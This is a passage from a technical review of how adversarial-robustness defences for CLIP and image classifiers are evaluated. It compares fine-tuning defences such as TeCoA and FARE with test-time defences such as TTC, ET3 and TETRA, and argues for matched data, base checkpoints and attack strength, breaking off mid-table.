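Xing and colleagues trained all the adversarially fine-tuned baselines themselves on the same 90,000 Tiny-ImageNet images, using two-step PGD at 1/255. They also fine-tuned CLIP on the clean images alone, which makes the comparison in the table close to a controlled experiment. PMG-AFT, another baseline, adds two terms to TeCoA that keep the model close to the original CLIP. All robust accuracies below come from ten-step PGD at 1/255.

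| Method | Tiny-ImageNet pictures | Their labels | Adversarial examples in training | Robust, Tiny-ImageNet | Robust, 16 others | Clean, Tiny-ImageNet | Clean, 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | no | no | 0.19% | 2.70% | 57.64% | 61.51% |
| Clean fine-tuning | yes | yes | no | 2.19% | 2.91% | 77.06% | 55.80% |
| FARE | yes | no | yes | 25.47% | 20.00% | 73.63% | 51.02% |
| TeCoA | yes | yes | yes | 48.64% | 26.54% | 70.86% | 40.25% |
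| PMG-AFT | yes | yes | yes | 46.12% | 28.76% | 66.85% | 42.30% |
| TTC | no | no | no | 20.64% | 39.17% | 51.84% | 59.75% |

Clean fine-tuning, which uses labelled images but no adversarial examples, raised CLIP's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by 19 points, so the model learned from the labels. Its robust accuracy rose by only 2.0 points there and 0.2 elsewhere. Labelled data alone gave CLIP practically no robustness, so seeing more labelled images does not by itself explain why TeCoA is robust.

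TeCoA and clean fine-tuning use the same images and labels, but only TeCoA trains on adversarial examples, so comparing them measures the effect of adversarial training itself. TeCoA's robust accuracy is 46 points higher on Tiny-ImageNet and 24 points higher on the other datasets, while its clean accuracy is 6 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet and almost 16 points lower on the others.

TeCoA and FARE both use adversarial training on the same images, but only TeCoA uses labels. TeCoA leads in robust accuracy by 23 points on Tiny-ImageNet but by an average of only 6.5 on the other 16 datasets, where it trails by 11 points in clean accuracy. Part of the 6.5-point lead comes from PCAM, a two-class dataset for detecting tumours in tissue samples, where TeCoA gets 48.24% and FARE 16.23%. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on PCAM under any attack. Without PCAM, TeCoA's average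 lead shrinks to under 5 points.

The comparison with FARE does not perfectly isolate the effect of labels, because FARE also has a different training target. A cleaner test would keep TeCoA's loss and replace each true label with the original CLIP's prediction. About 42% of those predictions would be wrong on Tiny-ImageNet, and the resulting drop in performance would show how much the correct labels contribute.

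TTC and TeCoA differ in many ways, so the gap between them on any one dataset can't be attributed to a single difference. But the gap varies across datasets, from 28.0 points in TeCoA's favour on Tiny-ImageNet to 12.6 points in TTC's favour elsewhere. The methods stay the same across these comparisons, while the test pictures vary in how closely they resemble TeCoA's training pictures. The datasets also vary in difficulty, which affects both methods.

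TeCoA's robust accuracy is lower outside Tiny-ImageNet mostly because it classifies far fewer clean images correctly there. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. For TeCoA, this share is 69% on Tiny-ImageNet and 66% on the other datasets, so it barely falls. TTC's share on the 16 datasets is also 66% against the defence-unaware attack, so its 12.6-point lead over TeCoA comes almost entirely from higher clean accuracy.

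TeCoA was trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which consists of images from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. This overlap did not put TeCoA ahead on ImageNet, one of the 16 transfer datasets, where it reached 18.89% robust accuracy against TTC's 38.41%.

Retraining the baselines on one dataset is good practice because it makes the rows above comparable, but those rows do not show each method at its best. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* follows the FARE group's finding that TeCoA performs better with ten PGD steps, two epochs and a different optimiser than with its original recipe. The same paper observes that TGA-ZSR, which was developed on Tiny-ImageNet, performs worse when moved to ImageNet with its settings unchanged. Experimenters who equalise the data also have to retune the settings, or the comparison will favour whichever method was designed for that dataset.

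### A second case, with ImageNet as the home dataset

If labelled images help mainly on similar data, a TeCoA model fine-tuned on ImageNet should do well on ImageNet and less well on, say, CIFAR-10. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for such a model alongside its own test-time defence, CSR.

CSR uses no labels or training images. It blurs the incoming image and compares CLIP's embeddings before and after, because blurring changes an adversarial image's embedding much more than a clean one's. If the similarity between the two embeddings falls below 0.85, CSR adjusts the image with three PGD steps, within a budget of 4/255, to move its embedding towards that of the blurred image and away from the original embedding.

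On ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model tested in full, TeCoA beats CSR on ImageNet (67.5% to 64.1%) but loses to it on CIFAR-10 (73.7% to 83.6%). This looks like the TTC result again, but before accepting it a reader needs to know what TeCoA was trained on, which attack budget was used, and which model the attack was computed on.

The training data was ImageNet for both fine-tuned baselines, so ImageNet is TeCoA's home dataset and CIFAR-10 is a transfer dataset. The test attack was ten-step PGD at 1/255. Nie and colleagues give the same figures for two smaller versions of CLIP:

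| CLIP version | Test set | TeCoA clean | TeCoA attacked | CSR clean | CSR attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 69.2% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 64.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 73.7% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 56.3% | 53.6% | 62.5% | 58.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 63.7% | 63.8% | 87.2% | 75.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 51.2% | 47.6% | 56.8% | 37.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-10 | 50.3% | 50.2% | 86.1% | 58.1% |

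On ViT-B/16, CSR beats TeCoA even on ImageNet, the dataset TeCoA was trained on, so TeCoA's advantage there does not hold for every version of CLIP. But on all three models, TeCoA does better relative to CSR on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, by 13, 6 and 18 points from the largest model to the smallest.

Nie and colleagues do not state the third fact, which is the model they attacked to produce TeCoA's scores. The scores are also odd. On CIFAR-10, the attack has no effect on TeCoA. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, TeCoA with ViT-B/16 classifies 5.2% of clean pictures correctly and 7.9% of attacked ones, although an attack aimed at TeCoA's own weights should hardly ever improve its accuracy.

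The results under stronger attacks give the same impression. In Nie and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack at 4/255 lowers TeCoA's average on six general datasets only from 66.3% to 65.0%. When Xing and colleagues trained a TeCoA model at 4/255 and attacked it at the same strength with just ten steps of PGD, its average over 16 datasets fell from 35.57% to 10.03%. They used a smaller training set and partly different test datasets, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The most likely explanation is that Nie and colleagues computed the adversarial images on plain CLIP and then tested every model on those same images.

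If so, TeCoA's "attacked" columns measure its resistance to an attack made against a different model, and a direct attack would lower them. The true ranking on ImageNet is then unknown, especially since CSR would probably also lose accuracy against an attacker who knew about it. The table therefore can't support the claim that labelled fine-tuning gives better worst-case robustness on the dataset used for fine-tuning.

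The clean accuracy figures, which do not depend on the attack, support the narrower point. With ViT-L/14, TeCoA's fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on ImageNet, from 69.9% to 69.2%, but by almost 20 points on CIFAR-10, from 93.4% to 73.7%. Xing and colleagues found the same pattern with a different training set and baselines they trained themselves. Labelled images help CLIP classify similar images but, under TeCoA's loss, make it less accurate on other data.

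### Extra data on RobustBench

Research on CIFAR-10 classifiers faced the problem of unequal data earlier and developed a partial convention for it. RobustBench has a yes-or-no column for whether each model used extra data. Real images from outside the benchmark's training set count as extra, with or without labels. Images from a generative model trained only on the benchmark's training set do not count, but a note beside the entry gives their number.

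The convention makes sense in light of how the field got there. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, started from a theoretical result that robust classification can need many more examples than ordinary classification. They proved, for a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, that the additional examples need no labels. Their practical method has three steps:

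1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled pictures.
2. Let it label 500,000 unlabelled pictures.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

This improved on the best earlier robust accuracy by more than five points. RobustBench lists the network at 59.53% under AutoAttack. It appears to be the base model to which Singh and colleagues later added RFI.

The 500,000 unlabelled pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which the makers of CIFAR-10 had chosen theirs, and Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select those most like CIFAR-10's ten classes. The method therefore needed fewer labels but used a great many pictures from nearly the test distribution. The collection's owners withdrew it in 2020 because of offensive labels, so a later group could not easily match this resource.

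In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) removed the need for external data. They trained generative models, including a diffusion model, on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images, then generated up to 100 million new ones for adversarial training. Their best network reached 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.69% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, mainly by using a better diffusion model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with model size and the amount and quality of generated data, then used the results to train a network that reached 73.71%.

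The top model in Bunzel's 2026 collection, at 75.28%, comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took the 73.71% network and suppressed small variations in its internal features after training. The latest gain in five years of leaderboard progress therefore came from a step other than adversarial training, applied to a network that gets much of its robustness from generated data.

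These figures do not measure the value of the extra images, because the networks also grew. They do show why a "no" in RobustBench's column can mislead. A model trained on 100 million generated images and one trained on the original 50,000 both get a "no". This correctly indicates that neither used outside information, since the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, but it does not show how much work went into each model.

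A "yes" for external data is also vague. It would cover both Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images and a defence built on CLIP, which was trained on 800 times as many. A table that includes both has to give the number of images and their source.

Generated images depend on external data if the generator was trained on it. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes using a large text-to-image model to make zero-shot classifiers robust, and objects that TeCoA needs training data on the scale of ImageNet. The objection is correct about the data that deployers must collect themselves. But the text-to-image model was trained on an enormous number of captioned images, and if ImageNet is counted as a resource for TeCoA, those images should be counted too.

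### One diffusion model, used in training or at test time

Diffusion models offer an unusually clean way to compare the two kinds of defence, because a defender can use the same one for either. Before deployment, it can generate pictures for adversarial training, and at test time it can purify each incoming picture. An experimenter would train one diffusion model on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, fix one classifier architecture, and run five versions:

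| Version | Training of the classifier | Diffusion model at test time |
|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary, CIFAR-10 only | not used |
| B | ordinary, CIFAR-10 only | purifies each picture |
| C | adversarial, CIFAR-10 only | not used |
| D | adversarial, CIFAR-10 and generated pictures | not used |
| E | as in D | purifies each picture |

All five use the same labelled pictures and no others, so differences in labelled data can't explain differences in their results. The gain from A to B measures the value of purification, and the gain from C to D measures the value of the generated pictures. Comparing B with D shows which use of the diffusion model is better, and E tests whether it is worth doing both. Computation remains unequal, because D requires extra computation before deployment and B requires it for every picture.

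Published results come close to this design for B and D. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reported 71.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for DiffPure, a test-time method, with a large network called WideResNet-70-16. The 66.10% model of Gowal and colleagues has the same architecture. Neither used pictures from outside CIFAR-10, though their diffusion models were not identical. On these numbers, a defender would do better to use the diffusion model at test time and skip adversarial training.

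Lee and Kim (2023) reversed the ranking of DiffPure and the model trained on generated images. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, they argued that the attacks in use were too weak for a defence that consists of many steps and adds fresh noise each time. DiffPure's own evaluation had used AutoAttack with approximate gradients. Lee and Kim used PGD, computed the gradients through the purification process itself and averaged them over repeated random runs. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy with the same architecture fell to about 51%, 20 points below the original claim and 15 below the model trained on generated images.

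Later work reports even lower robustness for purification. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) reports that earlier attacks, too, used faulty gradients. It also criticises testing only one random purification of each picture, because a real attacker can resubmit the same picture until the noise favours the attack. Correcting both faults removed most of the remaining robustness of DiffPure-style defences. A majority vote over several purified copies restored some of it, but a further attack defeated the vote as well.

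Meanwhile, methods that use diffusion models at training time have improved from 66.10% to 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a suitable test for networks that return the same answer every time. The present evidence therefore favours using a diffusion model to generate training data, at least for CIFAR-10 at this budget. This evidence does not come from a matched experiment, because no single study in this sequence holds the diffusion model, the classifier and the strength of attack fixed. Version E could still turn out better than D, even if B is much worse.

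### How to set up the data side of a comparison

For each fine-tuned method, the experimenter should first mark the test datasets that share pictures, classes or a source with its training set, and report them separately from the rest. If Xing and colleagues had averaged Tiny-ImageNet with the other 16 datasets, TTC's lead over TeCoA would have shrunk from 12.6 to 10.2 points, and the average would have hidden the reversal on that dataset. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which introduced TGA-ZSR, states that its result on Tiny-ImageNet "is not a strict zero-shot test", but still includes the dataset in its main tables. Datasets with partial overlap, such as that between Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, should form a separate group. Results on datasets with only two or three classes should appear beside the chance level, for the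 reason PCAM illustrates.

**A fair comparison matches the data or varies it on purpose.** Matching means that every method, including the test-time ones, may use the same pool. A deployer with 90,000 labelled images would check whether ordinary fine-tuning helps before running TTC on plain CLIP, so a comparison for that deployer should include TTC applied to a model fine-tuned on clean images. Xing and colleagues also tried TTC on adversarially fine-tuned models, which raises separate questions about how to divide the credit between fine-tuning and TTC.

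Varying the data is often more informative. An experimenter could fine-tune TeCoA on 1,000, 10,000 and 90,000 labelled pictures and plot its robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. The accuracy is CLIP's 0.19% with no pictures and 48.64% with 90,000, so the curve crosses TTC's 20.64% somewhere in between. The crossing point would be especially useful to a deployer, because it is the number of labels needed for retraining to match TTC. The same plot for FARE, with unlabelled pictures on the horizontal axis, would help the hospital with its unannotated scans.

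A fair comparison should include a clean fine-tuning control, trained with the same images, labels, number of epochs and learning rate as the adversarial version but without adversarial examples. If the control's robust accuracy stays near that of plain CLIP, as it did in Xing and colleagues' experiment, the rest of the gain comes from adversarial training. The control also shows how much of a method's loss of clean accuracy on other datasets comes from fine-tuning itself, which was 5.7 of TeCoA's 21.3 points in that experiment.

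The paper on text-guided attention adds a second control, which fine-tunes on adversarial examples with CLIP's original contrastive loss. Comparing it with TeCoA separates the effect of TeCoA's loss from the effect of training on adversarial examples. For a method that uses generated or unlabelled images, the control is the same adversarial training without those images, which is version C in the diffusion design. The settings need retuning whenever the training data changes. The table should give the number of images, their source, and whether the labels came from people, captions or another model.

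## Accounting for robust checkpoints

A test-time defence can also benefit from the data used to train its starting weights. When those weights are a robust checkpoint, the defence should be credited only with its gain over that checkpoint, such as the 1.5 points RFI added to its RobustBench model.

Comparing the defended model with a different, weaker trained model overstates the credit. Let $R(b,1)$ be the robust accuracy of base model $b$ with the defence on, and $R(b,0)$ its robust accuracy with the defence off. The defended model's lead over another trained model $b'$ then has two parts:

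$$R(b,1)-R(b',0)=\underbrace{R(b,1)-R(b,0)}_{\text{from the defence}}+\underbrace{R(b,0)-R(b',0)}_{\text{from the choice of checkpoint}}$$

Xing and colleagues, for example, also ran TTC on their fine-tuned versions of CLIP. PMG-AFT with TTC reached 30.81% robust accuracy, 10.81 points more than FARE without TTC. But PMG-AFT reached 28.76% by itself, so TTC added 2.05 points and the other 8.76 came from starting with a more robust checkpoint. The 10.81-point difference matters to a deployer choosing between only those two systems, but it is a poor measure of how much TTC helps.

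### Four cells instead of two

An experimenter can separate the two contributions by running every combination of base model (ordinary or robust) and defence (off or on), and reporting all four scores. These are the results for TTC and FARE, averaged over 16 datasets under ten-step PGD at 1/255:

| Base model | TTC off | TTC on | Added by TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.70% | 39.17% | +36.47 |
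| FARE | 20.00% | 33.85% | +13.85 |
| Added by FARE's fine-tuning | +17.30 | −5.32 | |

FARE and TTC each help considerably on their own. If their gains added up, FARE with TTC would score 56.47%. It actually scores 33.85%, which is 22.62 points lower and also below TTC on plain CLIP. TTC adds 36 points to CLIP but 14 to FARE, so its estimated value depends on which row a reader sees. Likewise, fine-tuning appears to help in the first column, without TTC, and to hurt in the second, with TTC.

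The combined system is 31.15 points more robust than plain CLIP, but there is no single correct way to divide the credit between fine-tuning and TTC. Counting fine-tuning first credits it with 17.30 points and TTC with 13.85. Counting TTC first credits it with 36.47 points and fine-tuning with −5.32. Printing all four cells lets readers see both splits.

Clean accuracy should also be reported for all four cells. It averaged 61.51% for CLIP, 59.75% for CLIP with TTC, 51.02% for FARE and 49.92% for FARE with TTC. On average, CLIP with TTC therefore beats FARE with TTC on both clean and robust accuracy. But FARE with TTC had higher robust accuracy on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, where it reached 35.84% compared with 28.75% for CLIP with TTC. The CIFAR-10 result depends on TTC's settings. TTC counterattacks below a set threshold, and when Xing and colleagues raised that threshold from 0.2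 to 0.25, the robust accuracy of CLIP with TTC on CIFAR-10 rose to 44.20%, though its clean accuracy fell.

All four cells were measured with attacks that don't take TTC into account, so the −5.32 doesn't show that fine-tuning makes a defended CLIP less safe. If an attacker bypassed TTC, only the base model's own robustness would remain, which is about 3% for CLIP and 20% for FARE on the same PGD test. Xing and colleagues describe an attack that accounts for the counterattack but report no scores for it. They advise using adversarial fine-tuning sparingly. The loss of clean accuracy supports that advice, but the robustness figures support it only as long as attackers ignore TTC.

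"TTC on" also means slightly different things in the two rows. For the fine-tuned models, Xing and colleagues still used the original CLIP encoder to decide whether an image needed a counterattack, because the fine-tuned encoders react so little to random noise. The fine-tuned encoder then computed the counterattack. Deploying FARE with TTC therefore requires storing and running two image encoders, and a resource inventory should list the original one as an auxiliary network.

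### Why TTC adds less to fine-tuned models

TTC added even less to the two models that Xing and colleagues fine-tuned with labels. In the table, the points lost to the attack are clean accuracy minus robust accuracy with TTC off, and the last column is TTC's gain divided by that loss.

| Base model | Robust, TTC off | Robust, TTC on | Added by TTC | Points lost to the attack | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
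| CLIP | 2.70% | 39.17% | 36.47 | 58.81 | 62% |
| FARE | 20.00% | 33.85% | 13.85 | 31.02 | 45% |
| TeCoA | 26.54% | 29.06% | 2.52 | 13.71 | 18% |
| PMG-AFT | 28.76% | 30.81% | 2.05 | 13.54 | 15% |

Xing and colleagues attribute the small gains to a loss of sensitivity. They added random noise to clean images and measured how far each encoder's embedding moved. Adversarial fine-tuning had reduced the movement by orders of magnitude, though less for FARE than for TeCoA and PMG-AFT. TTC makes small pixel changes, as an attacker does, so it has little effect on an encoder that hardly responds to them.

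This explanation fits the order of the rows, but part of the decline has a simpler cause. TTC mostly corrects images that the attack caused the model to misclassify, and the attack causes far fewer of these errors in TeCoA than in CLIP. TeCoA had at most about 14 points to regain, so TTC could not have added 36. The share of lost accuracy that TTC regains adjusts for this difference and still falls from 62% to 18%, so the loss of sensitivity remains a plausible explanation for the rest. One could test this directly by giving TTC a larger pixel budget on TeCoA and checking whether the gain grows.

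The second encoder may also affect the result. In the FARE row, PGD optimised each image against FARE's encoder, but TTC used the original CLIP encoder to check whether the image looked suspicious. An image that fools FARE need not have the unusually stable CLIP embedding that triggers the counterattack. If many such images lack it, TTC would not have counterattacked them. Reporting how often TTC counterattacked in each cell would show whether this happened.

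### ET3: the same checkpoints for every method

*A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Mirza et al., 2026) pays close attention to the base model when testing its defence, ET3. For CLIP, ET3 computes a number called the energy by comparing the image's embedding with the text embeddings of a list of class names. It then changes the image by one or two gradient steps to lower the energy.

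To compare ET3 with other test-time methods, Mirza and co-authors used the same robust CLIP checkpoints for all of them. They also adopted the settings of Sheng and colleagues, including a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. Some of the rival methods, such as R-TPT, classify many altered copies of each image. For these, they applied ET3 to the same copies and then ran the rival method as usual. The scores with and without ET3 therefore share the checkpoint, the copies and the rival method, so the difference is due to ET3.

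Sharing a checkpoint does not always put methods under the same conditions. The experimenters ran TTC on the same checkpoint as the other methods, using its public code and default settings, but Xing and colleagues had chosen TTC's threshold for ordinary CLIP. If a fine-tuned encoder were used for the threshold check, its embedding would move so little that almost every image, clean or attacked, would fall below the threshold. A fair test of TTC on a robust checkpoint therefore needs the original encoder for that check.

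The supplement to the ET3 paper lists the base model's score beside each defended score, so it is easy to see how much the gain varies. Across ten fine-tuned CLIP checkpoints, ET3 raised average robust accuracy by about 3 to 12 points. On five ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, it added 5.8 to 10.8 points. A single figure for the gain from ET3 is therefore incomplete without the name of the checkpoint.

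Mirza and co-authors also tested ET3 on LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. They ran LLaVA with ordinary and robust versions of its CLIP image encoder, each with and without ET3. The scores below are averages over two captioning tests and two question-answering tests, under attacks at 4/255. They are not percentages, because captioning scores can exceed 100.

| Image encoder and its training budget | ET3 off | ET3 on | Added by ET3 |
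|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 1.0 | 42.3 | +41.3 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 19.4 | 36.4 | +17.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 20.4 | 35.6 | +15.2 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 23.6 | 35.2 | +11.6 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 26.3 | 37.9 | +11.6 |

ET3 shows the same pattern as TTC. Fine-tuning with FARE at 4/255 adds 25.3 points without ET3 and subtracts 4.4 with it. ET3 and TTC change the image in different ways, so the cause is probably the attack more than either defence. The attacker optimised each image against the undefended encoder, and almost any later change to the image seems to disturb a perturbation that fools ordinary CLIP. Li and colleagues' simple baseline supports this, since it regained 34 points just by averaging CLIP's predictions over altered copies of the image. A perturbation that fools a fine-tuned encoder may well be harder to disturb, because it has already had to overcome that encoder's greater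 robustness.

If this is right, part of the large gain on ordinary CLIP arises because the attack is weak, as it doesn't take the defence into account. The ET3 supplement also describes a defence-aware test for the ImageNet classifiers, but all the ET3 figures here come from attacks on the undefended model.

### TETRA: a defence that needs a robust classifier

Some test-time defences behave in the opposite way and work only on a robust checkpoint. TETRA, which Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, tries to turn the incoming image $x$ into an example of every class in turn. For class $k$, it searches for the change

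$$\delta_k=\arg\min_{\delta}\;L\big(f(x+\delta),k\big)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The first term falls as the classifier $f$ becomes more confident that the image shows class $k$. The second term penalises large changes, where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the length of the change and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. After 30 gradient steps for each class, TETRA predicts the class that needed the shortest change. For example, if an attacked picture of a cat needs a change of length 0.4 to become a convincing cat and 1.2 to become a convincing horse, TETRA predicts "cat", even if the classifier first predicted "horse".

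This works only if the length of the change reflects what the picture shows. In adversarially trained classifiers, following the gradient towards "cat" tends to add features that a person would recognise as a cat's, so turning a horse into a cat takes a large change. An ordinary network's gradients don't have this property. A tiny, meaningless change can switch its prediction to almost any class, so the length of the change is a poor guide to what the picture shows.

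Blau and colleagues tested this by running TETRA on an ordinary network as well as on robust ones. These are their CIFAR-10 results for one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training of the base model | Clean, TETRA off | Clean, TETRA on | Robust, TETRA off | Robust, TETRA on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.26% | 93.04% | 0.00% | 1.11% |
| adversarial, perturbations of length up to 0.5 | 91.79% | 88.23% | 47.85% | 59.99% |
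| adversarial, pixel changes of up to 8/255 | 87.33% | 85.00% | 60.77% | 66.86% |

TETRA added 1.11 points to the ordinary network and 6.09 to the one trained against the test attack. The small gain on the ordinary network is unlikely to be due to poor settings, because Blau and colleagues tuned the step size and $\gamma$ separately for each classifier. They describe TETRA as needing neither training nor access to the training data, which is true if a robust checkpoint is already available. Without one, TETRA provides practically no robustness, so adversarial training should be counted among the resources it uses.

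The two robust rows show how much the training threat model matters. Both checkpoints come from the same earlier paper and share an architecture. TETRA adds 12.14 points to the one trained against a different kind of perturbation than the attack uses, and 6.09 points to the other. Even with the larger gain, the first checkpoint scores lower than the second does without TETRA. The paper's headline gain, up to 23 points on CIFAR-10, also comes from attacks that the base model's training had not covered. For attacks it had covered, the gain was at most about 9 points.

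The same paper also tests DRQ, an earlier test-time method, on each base model, so the two defences can be compared fairly. TETRA leads DRQ by 0.63 points on the robust WideResNet-28-10 in the last row, and by 1.02 on a larger network, WideResNet-70-16. Comparing TETRA on the larger network with DRQ on the smaller one would give a lead of 5.79 points, almost all of it due to the base model. On the ordinary network, DRQ has the higher robust accuracy, at 11.31%, but its clean accuracy is only 10.95%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, so every cell needs to include both accuracies.

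Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the base classifier and applied TETRA afterwards, as in the TTC evaluation. The gains on robust checkpoints therefore may not hold under an attack that accounts for the defence. The failure on the ordinary network is firmer evidence, because TETRA could not protect it even from an attack that ignored the defence.

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, report their results mainly as gains over the base model. Their defence first predicts the image's class, then runs the image through the network again with most of the internal features unimportant for that class switched off. It uses the training images to work out which features matter for each class. On RobustBench models, the average gain under AutoAttack was 2.6 points for CIFAR-10, 4.9 for CIFAR-100 and 2.8 for ImageNet. Under defence-aware attacks,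 they report an average gain of 1.5 points.

In Kulkarni and Weng's method, switching off features cannot help if the attack has already fooled the base model, because the first guess is then wrong. They therefore make the first guess by averaging the model's outputs over several noisy copies of the image. This averaging can itself add robustness, so a complete test would include another control, the base model with averaging but without the switched-off features.

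### Starting without robust weights

A deployer who cannot find a robust checkpoint might try to make one from the images that arrive after deployment. In *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) ask whether this can be done using only an ordinary pre-trained model and unlabelled images.

Their method, TgRA, starts with two copies of the same ordinary network. One copy, the teacher $g$, supplies the targets. The other, the student $f$, learns to match them on both clean and attacked images:

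$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(\hat{x})\big)\Big]$$

Here, $D$ measures the difference between two lists of class probabilities and is zero when they are identical, while $\beta$ sets the weight on robustness. For each image, PGD searches for the perturbed version $\hat{x}$ on which the student's prediction differs most from the teacher's prediction for the clean image. The weight update then reduces that difference. This is adversarial training with the teacher's prediction in place of the label.

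The choice of target matters because the student is not robust at the start. The older TRADES loss uses the student's prediction on the clean image as the target for its prediction on the attacked image, so early updates can degrade the target. The teacher never undergoes adversarial training, so its predictions stay much more stable. With half the CIFAR-10 test set used for adaptation and $\beta=6$, TgRA reached 28.54% robust accuracy, compared with 13.70% for a label-free version of TRADES.

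Bianchettin and colleagues also compared TgRA with four supervised methods that were given the correct labels for the same images. The table shows the most robust of the four in each setting, with results for images without added blur or noise. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD attack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Images for adaptation | TgRA: clean | TgRA: robust | Best with labels: clean | Best with labels: robust |
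|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training set | 88.22% | 46.39% | 79.22% | 45.68% |
| half the CIFAR-10 test set | 73.46% | 28.54% | 66.14% | 25.54% |
| half the ImageNet validation set | 64.13% | 33.88% | 52.21% | 28.81% |

So an ordinary network can become moderately robust without new labels or robust weights. However, this took half the CIFAR-10 test set (5,000 images) or half the ImageNet validation set (25,000 images). The student also went through 30 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, with five attack steps per update. With 5,000 images that Bianchettin and colleagues had altered with stronger noise, blur and colour changes, clean accuracy dropped to 42.70% and robust accuracy to 16.30%.

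Labels may still be useful, even though TgRA outperformed the supervised methods. The teacher had already learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images, and TgRA reuses those images in the first row of the table. The teacher also gives a probability for every class, which is more informative than a single label. Bianchettin and colleagues suggest that some supervised methods overfitted, becoming robust on the images used for adaptation but much less so on new ones.

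TgRA is closer to TeCoA and FARE than to TTC, despite the "test-time" in its paper's title. It produces a new set of fixed weights, so PGD can attack the whole defence. The paper's tables omit the starting model, but that model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was probably close to zero, like that of the ordinary network in the TETRA experiment. If so, nearly all of the 28.54% or 46.39% can be credited to TgRA.

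A deployer who can download robust weights would still do better to use them. The WideResNet-28-10 trained at 8/255 in the TETRA experiment has 87.33% clean accuracy and 60.77% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. TgRA's most robust result on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, using the whole training set and $\beta=12$, is 87.89% clean accuracy and 47.47% robust accuracy under PGD, which is usually a weaker attack. The architectures and training data differ, so the 13-point gap in robust accuracy is only a rough measure of how much a published checkpoint helps.

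### Checking the base model in a published table

Rows that readers will compare should use the same architecture. In the tests of ET3, TeCoA at 4/255 had 23.76% robust accuracy on a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and 32.85% on a large one, ViT-L/14. ET3 raised the small model to 31.87%, still below the large model without ET3. It raised the large model to 40.56%, a gain of 7.71 points. Measured against the small model without ET3, the large model's gain would appear to be 16.80 points.

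The weights should also be the same, and a method's name does not identify them. Xing and colleagues list a TeCoA model with a training budget of 1/255 that scores 34.89% on clean ImageNet images. Mirza lists a TeCoA model with the same budget that scores 70.53%. Xing and colleagues trained theirs on Tiny-ImageNet, and the one Mirza lists was almost certainly trained on ImageNet itself. A table should therefore list who released each checkpoint, its training data and its version. Bianchettin and colleagues do this for their ImageNet networks by giving the exact names of the weights in the torchvision library, which has released two versions for ResNet-50.

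A fair comparison also accounts for the training budget $\varepsilon$, which can differ from the test attack's budget. The ViT-B/32 version of TeCoA has 8.25% robust accuracy against a 4/255 attack when trained at 1/255, and 23.76% when trained at 4/255. If a table compared the second model plus ET3, at 31.87%, with the first model alone, ET3 would seem to add 23.62 points, although 15.51 of them come from the larger training budget.

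Finally, every defended score needs the base model's score beside it, from the same attack and test images. A figure copied from a leaderboard may come from a different attack or different images. Mirza et al. handle this well for the RobustBench classifiers. They report the score from their own attack alongside the AutoAttack score in grey, for instance 35.40% and 35.20% for a ResNet-50. With both figures, a reader can work out the gain and check that the experimenters loaded the right checkpoint.

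## Attacking both kinds of defence equally hard

Comparing two methods that share data, labels and starting weights is still misleading if one of them faces a weaker attack. AID-purifier, one of the nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested, is a good example because its base model stays fixed. It adds a second network trained to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. AID-purifier takes ten gradient steps on each incoming picture to make this network more likely to classify it as clean, then passes the result to the base model, an adversarially trained classifier.

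Croce and colleagues measured three robust accuracies on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

| System | Attack computed on | Robust accuracy |
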